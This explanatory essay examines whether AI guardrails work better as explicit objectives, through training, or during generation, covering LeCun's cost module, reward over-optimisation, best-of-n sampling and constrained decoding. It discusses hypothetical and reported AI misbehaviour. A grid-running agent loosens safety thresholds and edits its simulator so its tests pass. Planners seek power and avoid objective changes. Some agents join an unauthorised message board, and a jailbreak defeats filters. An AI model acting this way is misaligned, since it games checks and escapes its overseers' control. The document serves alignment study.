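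A cautious planner also needs a safe fallback for when it is unsure about every plan, and stopping isn't always safe, as Pandya and colleagues' car shows. Even with an excellent model of what will happen, both an ensemble and Scientist AI need someone to define what counts as harm.

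## What happens when the objective is wrong

Even a robot with a perfect world model could hurt people if its written guardrail didn't accurately describe the harm its designers wanted to prevent. How accurately they can describe that harm depends largely on whether anyone can measure it.

### From speed limits to empathy

Suppose a robot arm may move no faster than 25 centimetres per second when a person is within a metre. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's speed, a laser scanner measures the distance, and a line of code compares both with the limits. Even this rule has gaps, because a slow arm can still press someone against a wall or push a hot pan into their hand. But engineers know a lot about how machines injure people, and they can add limits on force and temperature.

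Some of LeCun's examples are nearly this concrete. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes a LinkedIn post where he listed "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, who wants AI systems to have something like a mother's instincts. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, the two guardrails LeCun considers essential are submission to humans and empathy. He compares such hardwired objectives to the drives that evolution gave animals and people.

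No sensor measures submission, so designers have to score something that sensors can measure. Suppose they add a penalty of 1 for every instruction that the robot hears and doesn't carry out. A robot that predicts perfectly will foresee that covering its microphone lowers the penalty, because it will hear fewer instructions. If the designers reward each completed instruction instead, the robot gains by getting people to ask for trivial things. The designers also have to decide whom the robot obeys when two people disagree, and what it does when someone orders it to hurt a third person. They could write a clause for each case, but every new clause can have gaps of its own.

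"Most people have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves," LeCun wrote on Twitter, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. But a manager's employees already have consciences, careers to protect and a fear of prison. In LeCun's design, the cost module has to provide restraints like these.

### Byrnes's objection

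Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give AI systems safe motives, tried to work out what code LeCun's cost module would contain. He concludes in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) that nobody knows how to write that code.

In a 2022 paper, LeCun suggests intrinsic costs for hunger, pain and a lack of novelty. Byrnes argues that all three would work against human control. For example, if a low battery raises a robot's cost and the robot predicts that people may not recharge it, securing its own power supply has a lower cost than waiting for permission. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Byrnes doubts that removing these costs would help, because a system may need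 curiosity to learn and because a useful goal like designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive. His argument applies mainly to systems that plan far ahead with many options, and less to something like a kitchen robot that plans 20 seconds ahead and has few ways to take control of a power supply.

The paper also suggests terms that reward the robot for social behaviour, such as being near joyful people and receiving praise. LeCun doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are joyful, whether it has human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. Designers would then train a network to predict these scores, freeze its weights and put it inside the cost module.

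Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin until they thank it deliriously. If the total is the scores for interaction, joy, company and praise minus the score for pain, this scene could earn 39 points, the maximum. A pleasant family dinner might score 8, 6, 9 and 3, minus 1 for pain, for a total of 25. A perfect world model makes this worse, because the robot would know exactly how to produce the heroin scene.

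The network may also score new scenes wrongly. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI finds that films of happy people score highly, and then that films with certain strange textures score even higher. Because the network's weights are frozen, this flaw remains.

The trained critic, which predicts future costs, is another source of error. Byrnes expects it to be most wrong about plans unlike any it was trained on, such as plans that use a new invention. The search would favour plans whose costs the critic underestimates. Designers could penalise unfamiliar plans, and Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he thinks the obvious versions would severely impair the system's ability to learn and do research.

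Byrnes says LeCun's proposal as written would almost definitely lead to AIs that want to kill us. His evidence for this is weak, because he had to fill in a few phrases from a position paper with his own guesses. He also says nobody has a better proposal that gives strong reason to expect safety. This claim is much easier to defend, since nobody has published a cost function for submission or empathy and shown that it works. He thinks a solution may be short, and guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but nobody knows what those lines would be.

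### A fixed cost and a changing world model

One reader objected that the cost module would read the world model's internal description of the scene instead of raw video, which might make it harder to fool. Byrnes agreed that this could help a little, but replied that LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed while the world model keeps learning, so the numbers the cost module reads can change meaning.

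Suppose the seventh number in the description gives the distance to the nearest person, and the guardrail raises the cost when that number falls below 0.3. After a month of further training, the seventh number might describe the brightness of the room and the twelfth might hold the distance. The guardrail's code would be the same, but it would now keep the robot out of dark rooms and no longer stop it from hitting people. The theorem about LeJEPA doesn't rule out this change, because it identifies the true variables only up to a rotation, and a quarter turn is enough to swap two of them.

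Engineers could freeze the world model, but then the robot couldn't learn about a new kitchen. They could measure distance with a separate scanner that learning doesn't change, which would work well, but there is no equivalent for empathy. Or they could train a network to translate the world model's changing description into fixed terms, and retrain it whenever the world model changes, but the guardrail would then depend on a learned network that engineers keep replacing.

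Labelling gets harder too. Byrnes gives the example of a person who feels physically good but is psychologically distressed. The internal description may emphasise either fact, and labellers would have to know which.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes repairing LeCun's design with a module called the Altruism Controller. (H-JEPA is the layered world model in that design.) The controller would record how much social and self-interested terms usually contribute to plans in each kind of situation. If self-interested terms influenced a plan unusually strongly, the system would stop and replan at a higher level. The reply concedes that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, and that the design would not be provably safe. It also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether plans show sound ethics and science.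 Byrnes answered that he had no idea, "Not even vaguely", what code would correspond to this, though he agreed that LeCun's proposal would be easy to improve.

### Objectives that succeeded too well

A planner with a perfect world model can still fail because its objective is wrong. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that played Nintendo games by search. From his own play, it identified which numbers in the game's memory tended to rise, then searched for button presses that would raise them further. It tested those presses in the game itself, so its predictions were exact. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the pile reached the top and left it paused, which prevented a loss but was not good play.

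Recommendation systems have done more damage. They score each video or article by an explicit measure, often predicted engagement, and show the user the highest-scoring items. This makes them one of the closest things in wide use to LeCun's proposal, though most don't plan. The systems met their objective by finding content that held people's attention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) cites research that found the gap between engagement and what people value was responsible for some of the clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation online.

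Nobody has reported a similar failure in a robot planner of the kind LeCun proposes, but so far these planners have done only simple tasks with few loopholes.

### What an omission can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved how bad the result can get when an objective leaves out something that people value. They describe the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point a gain in one attribute requires a loss in another. A robot receives an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and it improves the world by that measure for as long as it can.

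In one example, a platform's value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

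| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | The system's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system helps at first because it corrects a real imbalance, and a company that tested it early would be pleased. But gaining the final 1 per cent of the score then reduces value by almost 2 units.

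The outcome is worse under the general theorem. Total value will eventually fall below any given level if every large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

A smaller example shows why both matter. Let A be in the objective and B be left out, with A + B no greater than 0, and let the value to people be

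U = −e^(−A) − e^(−B)

Each extra unit of A adds less value than the one before, and each lost unit of B lowers the value by more. At A = 0 and B = 0 the value is −2. At A = 5 and B = −5 it is about −148, and at 10 and −10 it is about −22,000. But if B can't fall below −1, the value never drops below about −3.1. A robot that can ruin only a carpet is an example of this safer case. The theorem is most worrying for systems with wide powers that run for a long time.

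An inaccurate objective can remain useful even under heavy optimisation, depending on its errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often very large errors occur with how often very large gains in the true goal do. Choosing the highest scores still tends to choose good outcomes if extreme gains are more common, but further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful if extreme errors are. It is hard for a designer to tell which case applies, because tests are least likely to include these rare extremes.

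### Refining the objective

LeCun expects engineers to fix faulty objectives as they fix faults in machines. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said at a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

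Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give him some support, because their theorem assumes an objective that never changes. If people can check the results regularly and replace the objective or switch the robot off, they can guarantee a gain under three conditions. The objective must include the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they use. The robot must not sacrifice more of anything than its goal requires, and it must change the world slowly compared with how often people check. The guaranteed gains stop once there are more equally important attributes than the objective can include.

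Another solution is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. A hard guardrail does this for the harms its designers listed, but the theorem is about attributes they left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two methods leads to the best possible state if people choose each new objective well.

These results depend on the robot letting people change its objective, and Byrnes's argument about instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that an advanced planner would allow this. LeCun's design also makes frequent updates difficult. He writes in his 2022 paper that the intrinsic cost must be immune to outside modification as well as to learning. Presumably he would let designers revise it between versions, but a robot could do a lot of damage before the next version.

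Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare incomplete objectives to contracts, which leave gaps because of mistakes and the cost of drafting. Societies manage with incomplete laws and contracts, but a judge can reject a clever reading that defeats a contract's purpose, whereas a planner minimises its cost function as written.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) doubt that patching can keep up with very capable systems. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and has to reduce outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues say there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

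They put a lower limit on how much information designers must supply to make an objective safe:

bits required ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the best chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between the performance people require and what the agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective. If people require 0.5 and the agent would achieve 0.01 with an arbitrary objective, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designers must then supply 2.3 million bits, or only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, because they treat an outcome as the whole future record of what a system observes, which could take terabytes to describe. Nobody has measured p or D for a real system.

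The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets designers generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. But people can also generalise between groups. For example, someone who knows that it is wrong to loosen a grid's safety thresholds can guess that it is wrong to disconnect its alarms.

The result applies to any fixed objective that scores outcomes, whether people wrote it or a network learned it, so it also applies to RLHF. But fine-tuning has some protection. Marklund and colleagues show that even a crude objective can be useful if something limits how hard the agent optimises it, and one of their examples is the penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model. LeCun's planner has no such limit, though designers could add one by penalising plans that depart too far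 from ordinary behaviour.

### Requirements that ordinary software can enforce

If a requirement concerns a single action, designers often don't need to score outcomes. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied what they call symbolic guardrails, which are checks in ordinary program code. For instance, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the code confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

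Hong and colleagues first looked at 80 public tests of agent safety to see what rules the agents were supposed to follow. Of these tests, 61% had no stated rules, and another 24% had only vague ones, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven had rules precise enough to verify. The researchers took two of those seven, added a test of a medical-records assistant for which a language model wrote the rules, and sorted every requirement by whether code could enforce it.

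| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. When the agents had the rules only in their instructions, they broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. With the checks in place they broke none, because the code rejected every forbidden action. They also completed slightly more tasks, probably because they learned from an error message what to try instead. Several of these gains were not statistically significant.

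The 74% of requirements that software could enforce is not a reliable estimate for safety requirements in general. Two of the three sets of rules came from the few tests that already had precise ones, and Hong and colleagues found no such set for general-purpose agents. They also left ten medical requirements that code could enforce out of the experiment, because writing them down required a doctor's knowledge, such as the right units for each drug.

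The remaining 26% were mostly about tone, invented information, following steps in order, and common sense. One rule told the airline agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked. Hong and colleagues suggest that engineers could make this rule exact by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is the single word "compensation". The code would work as specified, but a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would get no compensation.

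Submission and empathy, the two guardrails LeCun considers most important, belong with the 26% and probably need a trained network. His rule about the knife can be written as a limit on speed and distance. The agents in these experiments were also ordinary language models, so a developer can use the exact rules without building a planner.

### What anyone can inspect

Fine-tuning is attractive for requirements that nobody can write down. A rater can recognise a cruel reply without defining cruelty, and training can extend thousands of such judgements to new cases. LeCun accepts that this works to some degree. According to 박, he said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That statement is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of his claim that these models are uncontrollable.

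A drawback of fine-tuning is that nobody can read the resulting objective. Training turns the raters' judgements into millions or billions of weights in a reward model, and their effect on the language model is spread over that model's own weights. OpenAI found that training had rewarded behaviour like cheating on impossible tasks, although it had never written that instruction. Developers usually discover what a model has learned by watching what it does.

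A planner's objective looks much easier to check. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, argues that people could read a plan before the system carries it out and reject it if it leads to a catastrophe. The reason for each action is also clear, because the system chooses actions that it predicts will have low-cost results. But people can only check a plan this way if they understand the predicted states. One commenter called the world model "potentially a shifting inscrutable mess" and asked how a cost term could point reliably to anything inside it. The post also warns that if designers train the modules together, the world model might begin to influence decisions as well as predict.

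How much engineers can learn by reading therefore varies from term to term.

| Part of the objective | What engineers can read | What they still have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit from joint sensors | The whole rule | Whether the sensors work |
| Minimum distance from people, using cameras | The distance and the penalty | Whether the network recognises every person |
| Empathy score from a trained network | Its weight in the total | What the network treats as joy or distress |
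| Trained critic | The score it gives a plan | Whether that score predicts later harm |

For the last two, an explicit objective is hardly more readable than a reward model, since both give a number that somebody can look up, but no explanation. The post similarly predicts that nobody will be able to tell from the whole system's parts whether its behaviour is safe, so developers would have to rely on simulations and attacks by testers, much as makers of self-driving cars do.

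Keeping the terms of an objective separate still helps engineers correct errors. If a robot restrains a patient because its empathy network scored sedation as happiness, engineers can find the high score in the log and retrain that network without changing the speed limit. When they retrain a language model to correct one behavior, they can't be sure which others will change.

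## Applying the same objective in training or during generation

Developers can change what a language model produces without retraining it by applying a reward during generation, either to choose among several finished answers or to adjust the probability of each token. They can compare this fairly with training on the reward by starting with the same model and using the same reward for both.

### Two routes to the same distribution

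*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF, DPO and controlled decoding (which is applied during generation) as attempts to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. The exact solution to this problem is the distribution that perfect RLHF would reach, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Training is meant to store this distribution in the model's weights, but a program can also draw from it without training. In the earlier example, the reference model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the harmful answer earns 5 units less reward. If the reference model writes 1,000 answers, about 200 will be harmful. The program gives each safe answer a weight of 1 and each harmful one a weight of e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, then picks one answer at random in proportion to these weights. The harmful answers have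 a total weight of about 1.3 and the safe ones 800, so the program picks a harmful answer 0.17% of the time, as the perfectly trained model would. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this method, called Soft Best-of-n, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

The jailbreak also has the same effect with either method. When its wording makes 990 of the 1,000 answers harmful, the harmful answers have a total weight of 6.7 and the safe ones 10, so the program picks a harmful answer 40% of the time. Moving the objective from training to generation therefore adds no safety by itself. Any difference between the methods must come from how closely each approximates the target, how much compute it needs, and what developers can change afterwards.

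### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n, which draws n answers from the reference model and shows the user only the highest-scoring one, is simpler and more common. Only the ranking matters, not the size of the gaps. If the reward model always ranks safe answers above harmful ones, and the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability q, the user sees a harmful answer only when all n are harmful:

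P(harmful) = qⁿ

| Harmful in the reference model | Best of 16 | Best of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 1 in 150 billion | almost 0 |
| 99% | 85% | 4.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 97% |

On the plain request, best-of-16 does far better than the RLHF target with β = 1. On the jailbreak it does worse, failing 85% of the time against 40%. Best-of-n can only choose among answers sampled from the reference model, so it can make no answer more than n times as likely as before. This limit helps when the reward model favours a bad answer, but here it keeps the probability of a refusal, which starts at 1%, from rising above 16%.

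Beirami and colleagues prove a limit on how far the method moves the model as a whole:

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Here π_n is the distribution of the answers users see. At n = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At n = 1,000, it is 5.9 nats. Each further doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats.

Researchers had long used this formula as an exact value. Beirami and colleagues show that it can be far too high. In their example, a model has only two answers, equally likely, and one is better than the other. Best-of-n soon returns the better answer almost every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes. For long texts, where a model almost never writes the same answer twice, the formula is nearly exact. A small divergence is a good sign that the model has kept its general abilities.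 It is much weaker evidence about rare harms, because raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 16 in a million hardly changes the divergence.

Khalaf and colleagues bring best-of-n closer to the RLHF target by drawing a new n for each request from a Poisson distribution. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, then returns the highest-reward response out of n, as best-of-n does. If the rewards are evenly spread, which developers can arrange by rescaling them, the method moves at most 0.007 nats further from the reference model than the exact optimum does for the same average reward. A developer could therefore reproduce the results of ideal RLHF on such rewards almost exactly, without training the language model.

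### Guiding each token

Best-of-n judges complete answers. Token-level guided decoding brings the score into the token loop:

1. The language model computes the probability of each possible next token.
2. A second network estimates, for each likely candidate, how much reward the answer would earn if it continued from there.
3. Software adds the two, in the form score = log π_ref(token | text so far) + w × V(text so far + token).
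4. It turns the scores back into probabilities, draws a token, and starts again.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) gives a formula that multiplies the model's probability for each possible next word by exp(wV), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. V is the second network's estimate for that word, and w sets how strongly the estimate counts, much as 1/β does in training. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat, and the model gives "First" a probability of 60%, "Ask" 30% and "I" 10%. If the estimates are −2, 1 and 0 and w is 1, the probabilities become 8%, 82% and 10%. The answer will probably begin by suggesting that they ask the neighbour.

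With a perfect estimate, this procedure would also reach the RLHF target exactly. Let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of a text s. If the software multiplies each token's probability by W(s + token)/W(s), the intermediate W's cancel over a whole answer, leaving π_ref(y|x) × exp(r/β)/Z, which is the RLHF target.

Nobody can compute W for a realistic model because it is a sum over every possible continuation, as Khalaf and colleagues point out. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible continuations when 100 tokens are left to write. Developers must therefore train the second network to estimate W, but a network trained to score finished answers can give arbitrary scores to fragments. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) trains the scorer on fragments instead, which works better in its experiments. But the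 paper also proves that the resulting distribution is a ratio of two RLHF distributions rather than a single RLHF distribution, which is intractable to match token by token. The equivalence, though exact in theory, is therefore only approximate in practice, as it is for RLHF itself.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a compromise in which the system writes several versions of the next block of tokens, keeps the one with the best score, and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally gives a similar balance of reward and divergence to choosing among whole responses, with a tenth as many versions.

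Guided decoding may well help with shallow safety alignment in practice, because the scorer acts on every token and not mainly on the first few. But the target limits how much it can help. In the earlier example of a forced opening, perfect training left an 87% chance that the model would continue with the harmful guide, and perfect guidance towards the same target leaves the same chance. To lower it, developers have to change the target, for instance by penalising harm more heavily.

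### What each route costs

| Method | Work for each answer | To change the objective later |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | One answer, no scoring | Train and test the model again |
| Best-of-n | n answers and n scores | Replace the scorer or change n |
| Token-level guidance | One answer, with scoring at every token | Replace the scorer or change w |

RLHF takes a lot of computation during training but adds none when the model generates answers, while the other methods add computation to every answer. How much they add depends heavily on the engineering. Rashid (2026) reports in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* that existing guided decoding took an average of 19.4 seconds per text on a summarisation task, while a faster version took 2.99 seconds. The older methods run the reward model separately for every candidate token, whereas the faster one scores the whole vocabulary in a single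 run.

Applying the objective during generation lets developers respond faster to a new problem. If users discover a dangerous kind of request, a company could have a stricter scorer running the next day without retraining the model, which could change its other behaviour. It could also use different settings for a children's app and a chemistry laboratory. This doesn't help with open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the scorer.

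Developers also move objectives from generation into training. Meta used best-of-n to pick good answers and then fine-tuned Llama 2 on them, which avoids repeated sampling. LeCun's robot similarly avoids repeated planning by turning plans into habits. In both cases, the system no longer uses the score to check what it does on each new request.

### When the reward is wrong

A reward model is a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. Optimising it too far makes the real outcome worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether this depends on applying the objective in training or during generation. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its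 ratings, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones, in training by reinforcement learning and during generation by best-of-n.

With both methods, the score from the large model (the "gold" score) rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For d, the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

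Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. If, for example, a is 1 and b is 0.4 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = 1.25 (n = 12) and returns to its starting value at d = 2.5 (about 1,400 answers). A company that drew 1,400 answers for every request would pay 1,400 times as much and give users nothing better than a single draw. Gao and colleagues fitted their own best-of-n curve to results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

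Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point to produce the same gain or the same damage. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before that score declined. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not make the model any safer at a given distance from the reference model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The models are now old, but the conclusion still holds that the flaw is in the reward and both ways of optimising will exploit it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimisation even in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fits it well.

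The closest recent comparison is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). A reward model with 70 billion parameters was used in place of the raters, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They applied each smaller model by best-of-n, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and by exponentially reweighting the same answers, which imitates ideal RLHF. The highest gold score rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under reweighting.

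Aouad and colleagues' theory puts the achievable gain at roughly √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence in nats. Beyond a K of about log M, more optimisation brings no benefit and risks harm. Adding data raises this limit slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%. They compared best-of-n with an idealised RLHF rather than training a language model with these rewards, so real training may behave less neatly.

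Several groups have tried to get the benefit of more candidates without the later decline. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first proved how far best-of-n can fall short of a good answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit on the shortfall is

C/n + √(n × ε²)

C is large when the reference model seldom gives good answers, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error. As n grows, the first term shrinks because the system is more likely to draw a good answer, while the second grows because the system is also more likely to draw one that the reward model badly overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1 for ten answers, 0.2 for 100 and 1 again for 10,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n does get this much worse.

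Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, caps how much more likely any answer can become, regardless of how many answers the system draws. Extra computation then makes the sampling more accurate instead of optimizing the reward harder. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's held steady. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, and steady improvement with a different cautious method. Khalaf and colleagues look for the turning point directly, but they need examples with both true and proxy scores to find it. True scores are easy to get for arithmetic, but someone has to judge whether answers are harmful, and the examples may not include the rare answers that matter most.

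### A filter followed by a ranking

Companies often use a safety filter to remove answers that look harmful, then a reward model to pick the most helpful of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* how this arrangement can fail even when the filter is very accurate. The filter will miss a few harmful answers. If those tend to earn the highest rewards, the reward model will pick them, and it will do so more often as n, the number of sampled answers, grows. Harmful answers could plausibly earn the highest rewards because full instructions for something dangerous can look more helpful than a polite refusal.

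Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The system then shows the user one of them 63% of the time with n = 100 and 99% of the time with n = 500. The filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the whole system's safety. In Wachi and colleagues' experiments with language models, failures increased with n mainly because harmful answers that the filter missed became more likely to outrank every safe one.

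A cap like the one Huang and colleagues use limits the damage. If 1% of the answers that pass the filter are harmful, one version of the cap keeps the harmful share of chosen answers below about 11% for any n. That share can still be well above 1%, and no method of choosing among the accepted answers can identify the ones the filter should have rejected.

### Constraints that a program can check

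Some requirements are all or nothing, and for these, checking answers as the model runs can do something that fine-tuning can't. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, a paper for the ICLR conference in 2025, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) ask for two things at once. Every answer must pass a yes-or-no check b, and apart from that the model should behave as it did before. The ideal distribution keeps the original model's answers that pass and removes the others:

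g(y) ∝ a(y) × b(y)

Here a(y) is the original probability of the answer y, and b(y) is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Fine-tuning can't reach g because the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, as Kim and colleagues point out.

Blocking banned tokens during generation guarantees that they never appear, but it distorts the rest of the text. Suppose half of a model's stories begin at a party and half at a funeral, and 99% of the party stories go on to use a banned word, compared with 1% of the funeral stories. If every story containing the word were discarded, 99% of the remaining stories would begin at a funeral. Blocking the word instead leaves the openings evenly split, and nearly all the party stories then have to change course to avoid it. To match the stories that remain after discarding, the model would have to take into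 account, from the first sentence, how likely each opening was to lead to the banned word.

Kim and colleagues prove that an autoregressive model that computes each token in a reasonable time sometimes cannot match the ideal distribution exactly. Their theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. In the proof, the model writes a puzzle of this kind followed by a proposed solution, and b checks the solution. The ideal distribution contains only puzzles that have solutions, so a model that matched it exactly would give every unsolvable puzzle a probability of zero. If that model also computed each token in a reasonable time, anyone could use its probabilities to find out quickly whether a puzzle had a solution, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

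The theorem shows only that some combinations of model and check have no exact autoregressive match. Some useful rules may still be learnable. A model that always answered "I can't help with that" would satisfy many safety rules perfectly, but it is difficult to obey a rule without changing the model's behavior in other ways.

Rejection sampling avoids the problem. The system draws an answer, checks it, and draws again if it fails. Every answer it returns has passed the check, and if the draws come from the original model, the returned answers follow g exactly. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the system can make unlimited attempts, and it may need a great many to produce a rare kind of answer.

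Kim and colleagues' system, GUARD, reduces the number of attempts by first fine-tuning the model to imitate g and then applying the check. They tested it on two artificial tasks:

| Task | Accepted from the original model | Accepted with GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-token text containing "amazing" | 0.23% (1 in 435) | 41.6% |
| A story with a sad start and a very positive ending | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 30.6% |

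The average number of attempts fell from 435 to between two and three on the first task, and from 200 to about three on the second. Simply telling the model to use the word "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became less varied and tended to use the word near the beginning. The texts produced with GUARD stayed close to the ideal distribution.

In this arrangement, training makes acceptable answers common, and the explicit check prevents unacceptable ones. But the guarantee covers only what b tests. In the first task, b checks for a string of letters, so the result is indisputable. In the second, a trained network has to rate the ending above 0.98 for positive sentiment. GUARD guarantees that rating, but the network could give it to an ending that isn't happy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty check will let undesirable text through. They hope to apply the method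 to jailbreaks, where b would have to detect harm.

Repeated attempts can make an imperfect check much weaker. For example, suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful answers and passes every safe one, and the jailbreak makes 99% of answers harmful. If the system keeps drawing until an answer passes, about half of the answers it shows will be harmful, because about 1% of draws are safe and about 1% are harmful answers that the filter misses. If the system instead refuses the first time an answer fails, the user gets a harmful answer only about 1% of the time. Developers of safety filters should therefore usually stop after a failure, even though this gives up the ideal distribution.

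### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps, also use extra computation on each request. They can try one approach, notice a mistake and start on another. This resembles a search, but no separate component scores the alternatives against a fixed objective. The model generates the steps token by token, like the rest of its output, and training has made useful steps more likely. Developers can train a model to go through its safety rules as it reasons, but the rules still affect its output only by changing token probabilities, as in any fine-tuned model.

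Longer reasoning can nevertheless make a model harder to attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer under various attacks. The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks, but the attacks' success rate still fell towards zero in many cases, with some important exceptions.

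In OpenAI's findings after the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the unauthorised message board. Both results can be right. More reasoning gave the model in the first case more chances to notice that an outsider was trying to mislead it. The agents in the second case were pursuing their task's goal, and extra reasoning gave them more chances to find a forbidden way to reach it. Reasoning makes a model better at pursuing whatever its training taught it to aim for, so its effect on safety depends on that aim. An explicit score on the final answer or action would still be a separate safeguard.

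### What survives of LeCun's claim

LeCun and Manyika discuss systems that generate many candidates and select the best, which LeCun calls "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, his criticism of language models does not apply to best-of-n, guided decoding or GUARD, or, arguably, to a chatbot whose answers have to pass a classifier.

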